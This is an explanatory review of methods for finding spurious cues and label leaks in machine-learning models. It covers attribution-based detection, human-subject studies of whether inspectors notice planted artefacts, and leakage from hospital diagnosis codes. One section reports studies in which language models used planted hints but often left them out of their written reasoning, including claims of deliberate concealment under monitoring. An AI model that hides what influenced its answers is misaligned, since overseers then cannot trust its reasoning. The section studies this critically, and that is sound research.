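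In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) first find the training examples that most influenced a prediction, then score the words inside them. One version takes the derivative of an example's influence with respect to each of its words. Suppose a classifier flags the harmless tweet "yo! that's sick" as toxic. The influence ranking might retrieve "shut up!" from the training data, and the word scores might then highlight the exclamation mark. The inspector can count which words are highlighted most often across many cases, or read the highlighted examples and look for a pattern.

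The combination can expose patterns that highlighting the test case cannot. In one task, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, and it tends to answer yes when the two share many words. The test pairs were built so that every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first, so highlighting shared words there would reveal little. Training pairs also contain unshared words, and the top-scoring training word was a shared one in roughly 38% to 81% of cases, depending on the version, compared with 16.7% for a random method.

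On film reviews that contained a rating such as "8/10", inverting the rating flipped 34% of the predictions, so the model clearly used it. Integrated gradients put a number from 1 to 10 among the top five words for 78% of these reviews. For the six combined versions, this share ranged from 48% to 99%.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested the method on nine graduate students who worked with similar models. They planted cues in film reviews, for example by inserting one of six neutral adjectives into positive reviews. Each student did three tasks, which used different kinds of cue and explanation, and saw ten misclassified reviews per task. The students could type in their own text to see how the model responded.

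| What the students saw | Artefacts identified | Average queries to the model | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlighted words in the review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Highlighted words in influential training examples | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most students gave up early when they had only whole training examples to read. That failure is clear even in a small study, but with nine tasks per method, the gap between 31.6% and 47.0% could easily be due to chance. The students also queried the model most often when they had the combined explanation, so their own experiments may explain some of its advantage. Their search should have been easier than a real inspection, because they knew that a word was linked to the sentiment and saw only reviews that the model had got wrong. Even with the best method, they identified fewer than half of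 the artefacts.

### Grouping heat maps

None of these methods shows an inspector which explanations to read. Idahl and colleagues removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from a training set, so that the word always went with a positive label. On test reviews that contained the word, the model's accuracy fell to 47.5%, about the same as guessing. Highlighting words made the fault obvious, but only in those reviews. Fewer than 3.3% of reviews contained the word, so an inspector who read ten at random would have at most a 29% chance of seeing it.

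Lapuschkin and colleagues dealt with this by computing heat maps for a whole class of photographs and sorting them into groups. They studied a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image model. Both scored well on the test set of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For pictures of horses, the network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider. The older model's heat maps often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's copyright tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

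Individual heat maps had already led the team to the tag. Their new method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), tested whether a program could find it with less reading:

1. Compute an LRP heat map for every picture in the class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering, which links each map to those most like it and looks for sets with few links between them.
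4. Use the gaps between successive eigenvalues, numbers that the clustering produces, to judge how distinct the groups are, and show the distinct ones to a person.

For "horse", the program found four groups. One showed horses and riders, another showed hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two showed the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. The neural network accepts only square images, so the software had padded the edges of the others. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the method revealed that the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes.

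Anders and colleagues repeated the horse analysis with newer software. The heat maps for "bird" formed one fairly even cloud, while those for "horse" had several small clusters off to the side. Each small cluster contained a slightly different version of the copyright notice.

They also ran a stricter check with planted artefacts. In each of ten two-class problems built from CIFAR-10, a set of small images, they put a grey square of two by two pixels in the top left corner of half the training images of one class. They trained five models with the square and five without it. The models trained with the square did consistently worse when it appeared on the other class, so they had learned to rely on it. If the clustering detected this reliance, those models' heat maps should have formed more clearly separated groups. In some problems they did, by a considerable margin, but not consistently.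 A small square that is always in the same place should be easy for this method to detect, so the lack of distinct clusters is weak evidence that a model is sound.

### Captions and groups for a person to audit

In 2026, several teams added language models to the search, so that a person could read a short list of named cues instead of comparing heat maps. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, did this for models that recognise sounds. Their program blanks out short segments of a recording to find the parts that most affect the prediction, and keeps roughly the top tenth. Six audio-language models describe the sounds in those parts. A text model then condenses each model's descriptions of 30 clips into five recurring concepts per class. The program keeps a concept only if it appears in at least three of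 the six sets.

To test this, the team trained sound classifiers on clips in which the target sound always occurred with another sound, such as applause with laughter. They then compared each classifier's recall on clips with and without the accompanying sound. Recall here is the average share of target and non-target clips the classifier got right.

| Target | Accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | Concept reported for it |
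|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Car | Male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The first four classifiers had learned to use the accompanying sound, and the program named that sound for three of them. For wind, it gave only the vague description "continuous sound", but an inspector could identify the sound by listening to the clips. The dog classifier had not learned to use the clock, and no clock appeared on its list.

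Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but this covers only the sounds they had chosen in advance. For an applause classifier trained without laughter, the list was "beep", "applause", "crowd noise" and "explosion". Most of the clips did contain crowd noise. The beep was probably music that the program had cut off abruptly, and the explosion was misidentified applause. Someone auditing that classifier would have to work this out, and the team did not test whether people could.

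Achara and colleagues' program looks for the image regions behind a suspected shortcut, such as a patient's sex in chest X-rays. It compares heat maps from three models:

- the model under inspection;
- a reference model, trained on data in which the suspected attribute is balanced across the labels;
- a model trained to predict the attribute itself.

If the inspected model's map resembles the attribute model's map in ways the reference model's map doesn't explain, the regions that produce this resemblance may contain the shortcut. The program then sorts these patterns into groups (eight in the main experiments) and shows typical images and error rates for each.

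The team tried this on five image datasets after deliberately skewing the training data. In one, 90% of the blond people were women and 90% of the others were men. Of the ten pictures most typical of one group, nine showed men, eight showed blond people, and the model got nine wrong. In a model meant to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, the shortcut regions clustered around the breast shadow and the area below the lungs. The groups also helped locate errors. The fifth of the held-out images that the program rated riskiest contained well over a fifth of the mistakes.

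This approach requires the inspector to name the attribute beforehand and have labels for it, so it can't find an unsuspected leak by itself. It also worked poorly on tissue slides, where differences between hospitals in staining and scanning affect the whole image. Covering the supposed shortcut regions on those slides widened the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups.

Other programs don't start from heat maps. *SPELUNKA* (2026) captions a collection of images, extracts the objects and settings from the captions, and looks for unexpected associations between these and a vision-language model's answers. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches the links between concepts inside a vision model and gives examples for the classes "freight car" and "hummingbird". *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model propose suspicious patterns in training texts. These programs reduce how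 much a person has to read, but they can miss a cue that the captioning or proposing model fails to recognise.

### Written reasoning from language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that an inspector can easily read. But the model produces this text in the same way as its answer, and nothing guarantees that it includes everything that affected the answer. Researchers test this by putting a hint in the prompt, which works like a small leak, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints, on average, in only 25% of the cases where it had used them.

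Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran a larger test in December 2025 on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main experiment used multiple-choice questions with one of two hints, each pointing to a wrong answer. One was a tag marking the answer as verified, and the other was a remark that a user who was usually right believed in it. With ordinary instructions to think step by step, 394 of 1,908 responses (20.7%) mentioned the hint. When Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes in 99.4% of cases. The rate of mentioning the hint was almost the same, at 21.8%, when the models were told that someone was monitoring their reasoning.

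Mehta's experiment does not establish its conclusion that the models saw the hints and deliberately left them out. The follow-up question, asked in the same conversation, mentioned hints, suggested answers and metadata, so a model could find the hint then even if the hint had played no part earlier. Mehta did not ask the same question after prompts without hints, so the experiment does not show how often the models would say yes anyway. A related test suggests they could do so often, because models told to look for hints reported finding some in 68.2% of 220 prompts that contained none.

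In most of the responses that did not mention the hint, the model also had no influence to report. Across the ordinary and monitored conditions, there were 3,008 such responses, and the model chose the hinted answer in only 382 of them, or 13%. Some of those 382 may have been ordinary mistakes. In one of Mehta's examples, the model correctly answers that GDP stands for gross domestic product and ignores a tag recommending another option, so its failure to mention the tag is hardly concealment.

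Mehta's figures have other problems. Mehta lists 317 cases in which a model followed the hint and then denied noticing it, but the reported rates of saying yes allow only about 33 denials across the two conditions. Mehta also detected mentions by searching for words such as "notice" and "expert", without checking the results against human readers. The detection method can greatly affect the measured rate. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites an analysis in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

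Young's own study is a fairer test because it counted only cases in which the hint changed the answer. Across 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, the share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning. Either way, an inspector should read the full reasoning where it is available, though some newer commercial models provide only a summary.

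The missing mentions have other possible explanations. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint might slightly bias many steps, in which case there may be no single moment when the model "uses" it. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash, mentioned hints far more often when the hints were equations to work through than when they gave the answer directly. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness.

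An inspector who finds no suspicious cue in a model's reasoning has learned little about whether the model used one, whatever the reason for the omission. In a further experiment by Mehta, instructing models to report such cues raised the share of responses mentioning the misleading hint from 51.4% to 86.4%, but the share of correct answers fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the rate at which models followed the hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%.

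## Experiments on whether people notice the artefact

The simulated users in LIME's early tests recognised every bad feature they saw. Ribeiro and colleagues also ran two experiments, one with words and one with photographs, to see whether real people could do the same, and both succeeded. Later experiments with less obvious artefacts gave weaker results.

### Choosing between two newsgroup classifiers

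For the experiment with words, the researchers trained two versions of the classifier that separates atheist from Christian posts. They trained one on the original posts, with all their headers and names, and the other after removing by hand many of the features that would not carry over to other texts. They then tested both on web pages from outside the newsgroups, 819 about atheism and 819 about Christianity.

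| Training posts | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on outside web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who went by the held-out scores would choose the wrong classifier. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each worker saw six documents with both classifiers' explanations side by side, with at most six words in each explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world.

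Each of the four conditions had 100 workers. The explanations came either from LIME or from a greedy method, which removes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes. The documents were chosen either at random or by submodular pick. Workers were good at finding the better classifier in all four conditions. They did best with LIME and submodular pick, and submodular pick was much better than random selection.

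This task is easier than inspecting a single model, because the workers knew that one classifier was better and could compare the two word lists directly. An inspector usually has one model and does not know whether anything is wrong with it. The workers also did not have to decide whether the better classifier was good enough, and it probably wasn't, since its accuracy was 69.0% on a task where guessing gives 50%. No group saw the documents and predictions without explanations, so the experiment does not show how much the explanations added.

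### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad model for the experiment with photographs. They picked 20 training pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 other pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

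The team then showed ten of the model's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the model to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. Three judges read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

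| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The second row is good evidence that the explanations helped the students identify the cue. Before seeing the explanations, even the students who mentioned snow suggested other patterns too. Afterwards, they were much more certain.

The drop in trust is harder to interpret because the experiment had no sound model. Calculating warranted trust requires the share of students who accepted a sound model and the share who accepted a faulty one. The table gives only the second, which fell from 37% to 11%. Suppose the students would have accepted a sound model 80% of the time without explanations and 54% of the time with them. Warranted trust would then have been 0.43 either way, and the explanations would only have made the students less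 willing to accept any model, sound or faulty.

The experiment also had no control group that looked at the same ten pictures twice without seeing an explanation. Some students might have spotted the snow on a second look, particularly after being asked how the model worked. Being asked the same questions again may also have suggested to students that their first answers were wrong.

### Dogs on planted backgrounds

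In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) did include a sound model. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of them had some experience with machine learning. The participants acted as quality testers at a company selling programs that recognise animals. For each model, they saw photographs of dogs, each with the predicted breed and a heat map. They then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

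To make a faulty model, the researchers gave each of ten dog breeds its own background in the training photographs. Every Saint Bernard appeared in front of a waterfall, for instance, and every pug on a highway. The photographs in the experiment paired breeds with backgrounds in the same way, so the model's predictions should have looked mostly right.

The heat maps came from three methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many copies of a picture, each with random noise added.

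| Heat map | Sound model, median | Faulty model, median | Sound model, mean | Faulty model, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Participants rated the sound model well above the faulty one with the gradient and SmoothGrad, but rated the faulty model slightly higher on average with integrated gradients.

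Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people failed to identify faulty models from heat maps and relied mainly on the predicted labels. This fits the results for other kinds of fault. A model trained on random labels, for example, got median ratings of 1, 2 and 1 with the three methods. Participants rejected it because it named the wrong breeds, which they could see without a heat map.

The conclusion fits the results for planted backgrounds less well. Most participants said their reason was that the heat map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, so they apparently did use the heat maps when the labels did not worry them. Some still recommended the faulty model, and the ratings varied more than for the other faults.

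Because everyone saw heat maps, some of the low ratings may have come from the photographs themselves. A tester who sees a pug on a highway may well wonder about the data even without a heat map.

### Artefacts the inspector does not expect

In a second project, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used less conspicuous artefacts: a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. They added each one to a single class in training sets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty.

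Planting an artefact does not guarantee that a model will use it, so the team measured each model's reliance with a spurious score. If *f*(*x*) is the class the model predicts for image *x*, and *j* is the class that had the artefact in training, then

spurious score = P( *f*(*x* with artefact) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* )

The score is the share of images that switch to class *j* when the artefact is added, counting only clean images that the model had put in some other class. Suppose a model classifies 200 of 1,000 untagged hand X-rays as "pre-puberty". The researchers add the tag to the other 800, and 720 of them switch to "pre-puberty", so the score is 720/800 = 0.9.

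The team called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the artefacts, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every artefact and every class. These thresholds make it clear which models are faulty, but they leave out the models in between. A model that scored 0.4, for example, could still do plenty of harm and might be harder to catch.

The researchers recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. Participants then rated dog-breed models on the same five-point scale as before. Some saw only the models' predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores for named concepts, or the training examples with the most influence on a prediction.

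| What participants saw | Not told, sound model | Not told, faulty model | Told, sound model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influential training examples | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |

The numbers are median ratings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, apparently from the group that saw only predictions. Two groups with the same median can still differ significantly, because the test compares means.

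Adebayo and colleagues concluded that when participants had not been told about possible artefacts, none of the explanations led them to reject the faulty model conclusively. Among those who had been told, only the group given TCAV explanations rejected it.

### How far "ineffective" holds

Outright rejection is a demanding standard. Without a warning, participants who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a median of 4, so at least half of them would probably or definitely have recommended it. The median was 3 with each kind of explanation, so at least half would not have recommended it. Someone who answers 3 might ask for more tests, which is useful unless the company sells models by default when nobody actively opposes them.

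The difference in ratings between the sound and faulty models is a better measure of whether the explanations helped. Without a warning, the difference was one point for SmoothGrad and for TCAV, and zero for influential examples and for predictions alone. Influential examples lowered the ratings of both models, so they made people more cautious without helping them tell the two apart.

The same comparison makes TCAV's success among the warned participants less impressive. Their medians were one point lower than the unwarned group's for both models (3 instead of 4 for the sound model, 2 instead of 3 for the faulty one), so the difference between the models was still one point. The warning may have made people more suspicious in general without helping them tell which model was faulty. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, and they do not show what share of participants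 would have accepted each model.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared explanations by computer. For heat maps, they used a standard measure of how similar two pictures look. They describe scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons:

- The known spurious signal detection measure compares the faulty model's heat map, for an image with the artefact, with an ideal map that marks only the artefact. A high score is good.
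- The cause-for-concern measure compares the faulty and sound models' maps for an image without the artefact. A high score is bad, because an inspector who saw only such images would have nothing to notice.
- The false alarm measure compares the two models' maps for an image with the artefact. A high score is bad here too, because the sound model then appears to use the artefact as well.

For the hospital tag, three of the four heat-map methods had cause-for-concern scores between 0.32 and 0.42 on all three datasets. The fourth, guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals as it works back through the network, scored 0.64 to 0.75. On the researchers' own scale, 0.32 to 0.42 is weak similarity or only just above it, so the faulty and sound models' maps looked rather different. The researchers still took the scores as evidence that heat maps fail to reveal an unknown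 artefact.

An inspector still might not have been able to use the difference. Two sound models trained from different random starting points might also produce maps that look only weakly alike, and a person with a single model has no sound version to compare it with. The low scores are therefore poor evidence for either side.

### A program that can tell the models apart

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations may contain information about an artefact even if people cannot see it. They replaced the human inspector with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether a faulty or a sound model produced it.

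The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier sees equal numbers of explanations from both kinds of model, the lowest average error it can reach, measured in bits, is

lowest error = 1 − *D*(*P*, *Q*)

Here *P* is the distribution of explanations from faulty models, *Q* is the distribution from sound ones, and *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The classifiers were seldom accurate enough to estimate it well, so the researchers used their accuracy as the explainer divergence score instead. A score of 0.5 means the classifiers did no better than guessing.

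The researchers used two sets of simple computer-drawn shapes and planted a small square, a stripe, or noise covering the whole image. For each artefact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, then judged those of the remaining 30 of each.

| Explanation | Score on flat shapes | Score on 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
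| Influential training examples | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concepts extracted from the model | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

On the 3D shapes, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time when judging from heat maps whether a model was faulty, even for images that neither contained the artefact nor belonged to the class linked to it. Cardozo and colleagues could see no sign in those maps that the model was faulty.

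They also criticised the three similarity measures. They created a set of ideal heat maps, which highlighted the stripe whenever a faulty model would use it, and another set of random noise. The cause-for-concern measure hardly distinguished the two sets, at 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise. Their own score was 0.82 for the ideal maps and 0.51 for the noise.

These results show that the explanations contain information, but the subtitle also suggests that they may be effective for detecting *unknown* spurious correlations. The classifier was trained on explanations from 140 models with known faults, all trained with or without the same artefact. An inspector with one model and no idea what might be wrong has no such examples. A fairer test would train the classifier on some artefacts and check whether it recognised models that used a different one.

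The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Adebayo's team found that people learn little from the explanations, and Cardozo's team found that much of the information is in a form people probably can't see.

### Heat maps that highlight an unused artefact

An inspector can also wrongly suspect a sound model. In Adebayo and colleagues' tests with the hospital tag, false alarm scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.73. The sound models' heat maps often highlighted the tag, although adding it rarely changed their predictions.

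In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained one group of models on data where 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In a second training set, half of each class had the watermark, so it carried no information about the animal. A third set had no watermarks. The models trained on the first set learned to use the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same imbalance, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

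The team then computed heat maps with five methods and measured how bright the watermarked area was compared with the whole picture. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which does not involve a model. If integrated gradients mainly trace edges, that might also be why Adebayo's quality testers could not use them to tell a sound model from a faulty one.

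Some of this highlighting may be accurate. The models trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean images, which fell to 0.87 when half the images of each animal had a watermark. The watermark evidently disturbed their predictions even though they had never learned to use it. A heat map can correctly show that something affected one prediction and still give the wrong impression of what the model learned. Clark and colleagues also ignored whether each pixel counted as evidence for "cat" or for "dog", and using that information might have helped distinguish the models.

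A bright patch over a tag is therefore weak evidence by itself. Lapuschkin and colleagues' discovery of the copyright tag in the horse pictures still holds, because they also moved the tag and saw the predictions change.

### Data scientists and faults in a table

Most of these experiments used photographs and deep networks, but *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) used a table of US census records from 1994 and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work and then built those problems into the task. Eleven other data scientists, all from a large technology company, explored the data and the model. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can read the curves directly.

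| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| The data are from 1994 and may no longer apply | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty mistakes are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| For 10% of high earners, the researchers replaced the age with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two columns contain the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours are in arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
| One kind of employer appears under three different names | 1 of 11 |

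The researchers altered ages only in the records of high earners, so an age of 38 became evidence of a high income. This kind of label leak can arise when somebody fills in missing values. In the plots, predicted income jumped at age 38.

Seven of the eleven participants did not question the jump, even though one task asked them directly about the relationship between age and income. The scoring was generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as finding the problem. One participant saw the jump and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate statistical test, found that it agreed with SHAP, and was satisfied, although such a test could only confirm that the pattern was in the data, not show how it got there.

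On average, participants found about 2.5 of the six problems, but they rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Every participant worked with a tool, so the study cannot show whether the tools helped.

The team then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Some saw the real plots, and others saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw the rearranged plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to mention suspicions about the data or the model, and they rated the model just as ready for deployment.

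Across all the groups, about two thirds of respondents rated the model as more ready than not. Every group was rating the model with the leak at age 38, so even those who saw the real plots had reason to be cautious. Respondents with more experience in machine learning gave lower ratings, as did those who read the plots more accurately. Most people had trouble with the plots, and only 5.6% could accurately say what the score in an explanation of a single prediction represented. Kaur and colleagues found that many respondents relied on intuition or made up a plausible story to fit the chart.

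### Seeing a cue without objecting to it

In the census study, some people saw the leak and did not mind it. Müller and Klausing (2026) investigated this kind of response in *When more precision is worse*, with 59 people from a university's participant pool. A simulated AI system judged from pictures whether people near railway tracks were in danger, and explained each judgement by showing five other pictures that it supposedly treated as similar.

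Participants had to work out what the system was using from what the five pictures had in common. If everyone in them stood close to the tracks, the system was using distance. If all five had the same scenery as the original, it was using the background, which had nothing to do with the danger. Participants rated how well the system had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Rating when it stayed the same | Rating when it varied |
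|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants gave the system higher ratings when it stuck to the three relevant features. A sensible inspector would give lower ratings when the background stayed the same, but participants' ratings for the same and varied backgrounds differed only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. The two background ratings were within five points of each other for 40 of the 59 participants. Of the rest, 14 preferred the same background and 5 preferred a varied one.

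An introductory video had warned participants that overly similar pictures raised doubts about whether the system would cope with new scenes. The video used dogs as its example, and most people apparently did not apply the lesson to railways. In some combinations, for instance when the distance and direction varied but the action did not, they even preferred a repeated background, which is close to favouring a system that relies on the scenery instead of the danger.

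Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have judged only whether the pictures matched in ways that matter for danger, which is an easier question than what the system used. Müller and Klausing did not ask participants whether they had noticed the repeated background, so they cannot separate those who missed it from those who saw it and did not draw the right conclusion. The participants were also novices, and railway or AI experts might have reacted differently.

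### Why people caught some artefacts and missed others

The studies differ in their participants, tasks and artefacts, so comparing them can only suggest why their results differ. Three factors seem important: whether the explanation makes the artefact visible, whether the inspector already suspects it, and whether the inspector knows that a good model should not use it.

Snow was easy to see because it covered a large part of the picture, and LIME could highlight it as a few patches. Almost half of the students had thought of it before they saw any explanation. The blurred backgrounds in Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 tests were much harder to show. When a faulty model received a blurred image, its heat map scored only 0.13 to 0.35 for similarity to the ideal map, compared with 0.47 to 0.88 for the hospital tag. TCAV also did poorly on the blur, even when the researchers tested for it by name.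 They also tried a program that cuts images into pieces and looks for concepts among them, but it isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images and did not work for stripes or blur.

The choice of pictures also made the snow easier to notice, because two of the ten predictions were mistakes that suggested the model was relying on it. If all ten predictions had been correct, the students would have had less reason to suspect the snow.

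People are most likely to notice a problem when they have a specific reason to suspect it. The data scientists were best at spotting the age of the census data, probably because the researchers asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work today, which comes close to stating the problem. The question about age and income only directed them to the right column, and four of eleven found the leak. A general warning may help even less, as the one-point drop for both models in the TCAV group suggests.

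Even when a cue is visible and in the right place, people can miss the problem if the cue seems reasonable. Anyone who knows a little about religion can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with God, and anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf. But people in their late thirties often do earn more than younger people, so a jump at 38 seems plausible. To see that it is wrong, a person has to ask why the effect appears at 38 and not at 37 or 39. One survey respondent with only two months of machine learning experience did roughly this, objecting that the people in the spike would soon grow older.

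## Deciding whether a suspicious feature is a leak

One data scientist in the census study saw that predicted income jumped at age 38, found it odd, and accepted it anyway. An explanation can show that a model uses a feature, but not whether it should. That depends on where the feature's values come from and what people will do with the prediction. An inspector can work through four questions:

1. When does the value enter the record, compared with the moment of prediction?
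2. Who or what produces it?
3. Does it follow from the outcome, or help define the label?
4. Will its link with the label hold where people use the model?

### When the value enters the record

Hospitals record each patient's illnesses as standard diagnosis codes, mainly for billing. Staff can revise the codes during a stay and finalise them only after the patient has left or died. Someone who arrives with stomach pain may end up with codes for appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest, but the first day's record would mention only the pain.

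*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these codes reveal. The team used MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, with 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients. About 2% of the admissions ended in death. The team trained three common kinds of model to predict these deaths from the codes alone, without vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. The AUCs on held-out admissions were 0.971, 0.973 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that used much more of the record. The team split the data by admission date, but this could not expose the leak because in both periods staff added the codes late.

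One of the models is a logistic regression. It gives each code an odds ratio, which is the factor by which the code multiplies the odds of death if the other codes stay the same.

| Diagnosis code | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding around the brain, with deep coma | 390 | 29 to 5,284 |
| Cardiac arrest | 220 | 160 to 302 |
| Brain death | 113 | 13 to 948 |
| Palliative care | 98 | 83 to 116 |
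| Transient loss of vision | 96 | 46 to 203 |
| Acute sinusitis | 37 | 12 to 112 |

The cardiac arrest code would raise a predicted risk of 2% to about 82%. The brain death code has a lower odds ratio, even though brain death is practically the outcome itself. The wide interval around that odds ratio suggests that few patients had the code. The size of a number in an explanation is therefore a poor guide to how blatant a leak is.

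Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 studies that built prediction models from MIMIC-IV or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current hospital stay, 37 (40%) used diagnosis codes from that stay, although the documentation of both databases warns against this. The reviewers started with the most cited studies, so the share among all such studies could differ. They did not measure how much the codes inflated each study's results.

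Some of the important codes were much harder to interpret. In the model built with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, a broken shoulder blade ranked fifth and a superficial injury to the cornea ranked 17th, ahead of bleeding inside the brain. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that when doctors record a scratched eye, the patient probably has nothing worse, so the code may signal a low risk of death.

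This is only a guess, and the ranking does not show that the code lowers the predicted risk. XGBoost's importance score measures how much a feature improves the model's fit, not in which direction it moves the prediction. Unconscious patients can also get scratched corneas because their eyes do not close fully, which would point to a higher risk. In this database, the inspector can reject the code without knowing which explanation is right, because staff finalised it after discharge. If a hospital recorded eye injuries on arrival, the same feature would pass the timing test, and the inspector would have to consider what it means.

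Values recorded late also cause leaks outside hospitals. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025) describes a project to predict which engineering students would drop out. The first models were implausibly accurate because they used two administrative variables that the university had recorded after the outcome.

### Who or what produces the value

Suppose a hospital stored the exact time of every referral to palliative care. The referral would usually come before the death, so it would pass the timing test. But *From Sentiment to Signal* points out that talk of comfort care in a patient's notes follows from a decision doctors have already made. The predictions of a model that relied on the referral would therefore repeat the doctors' own judgment.

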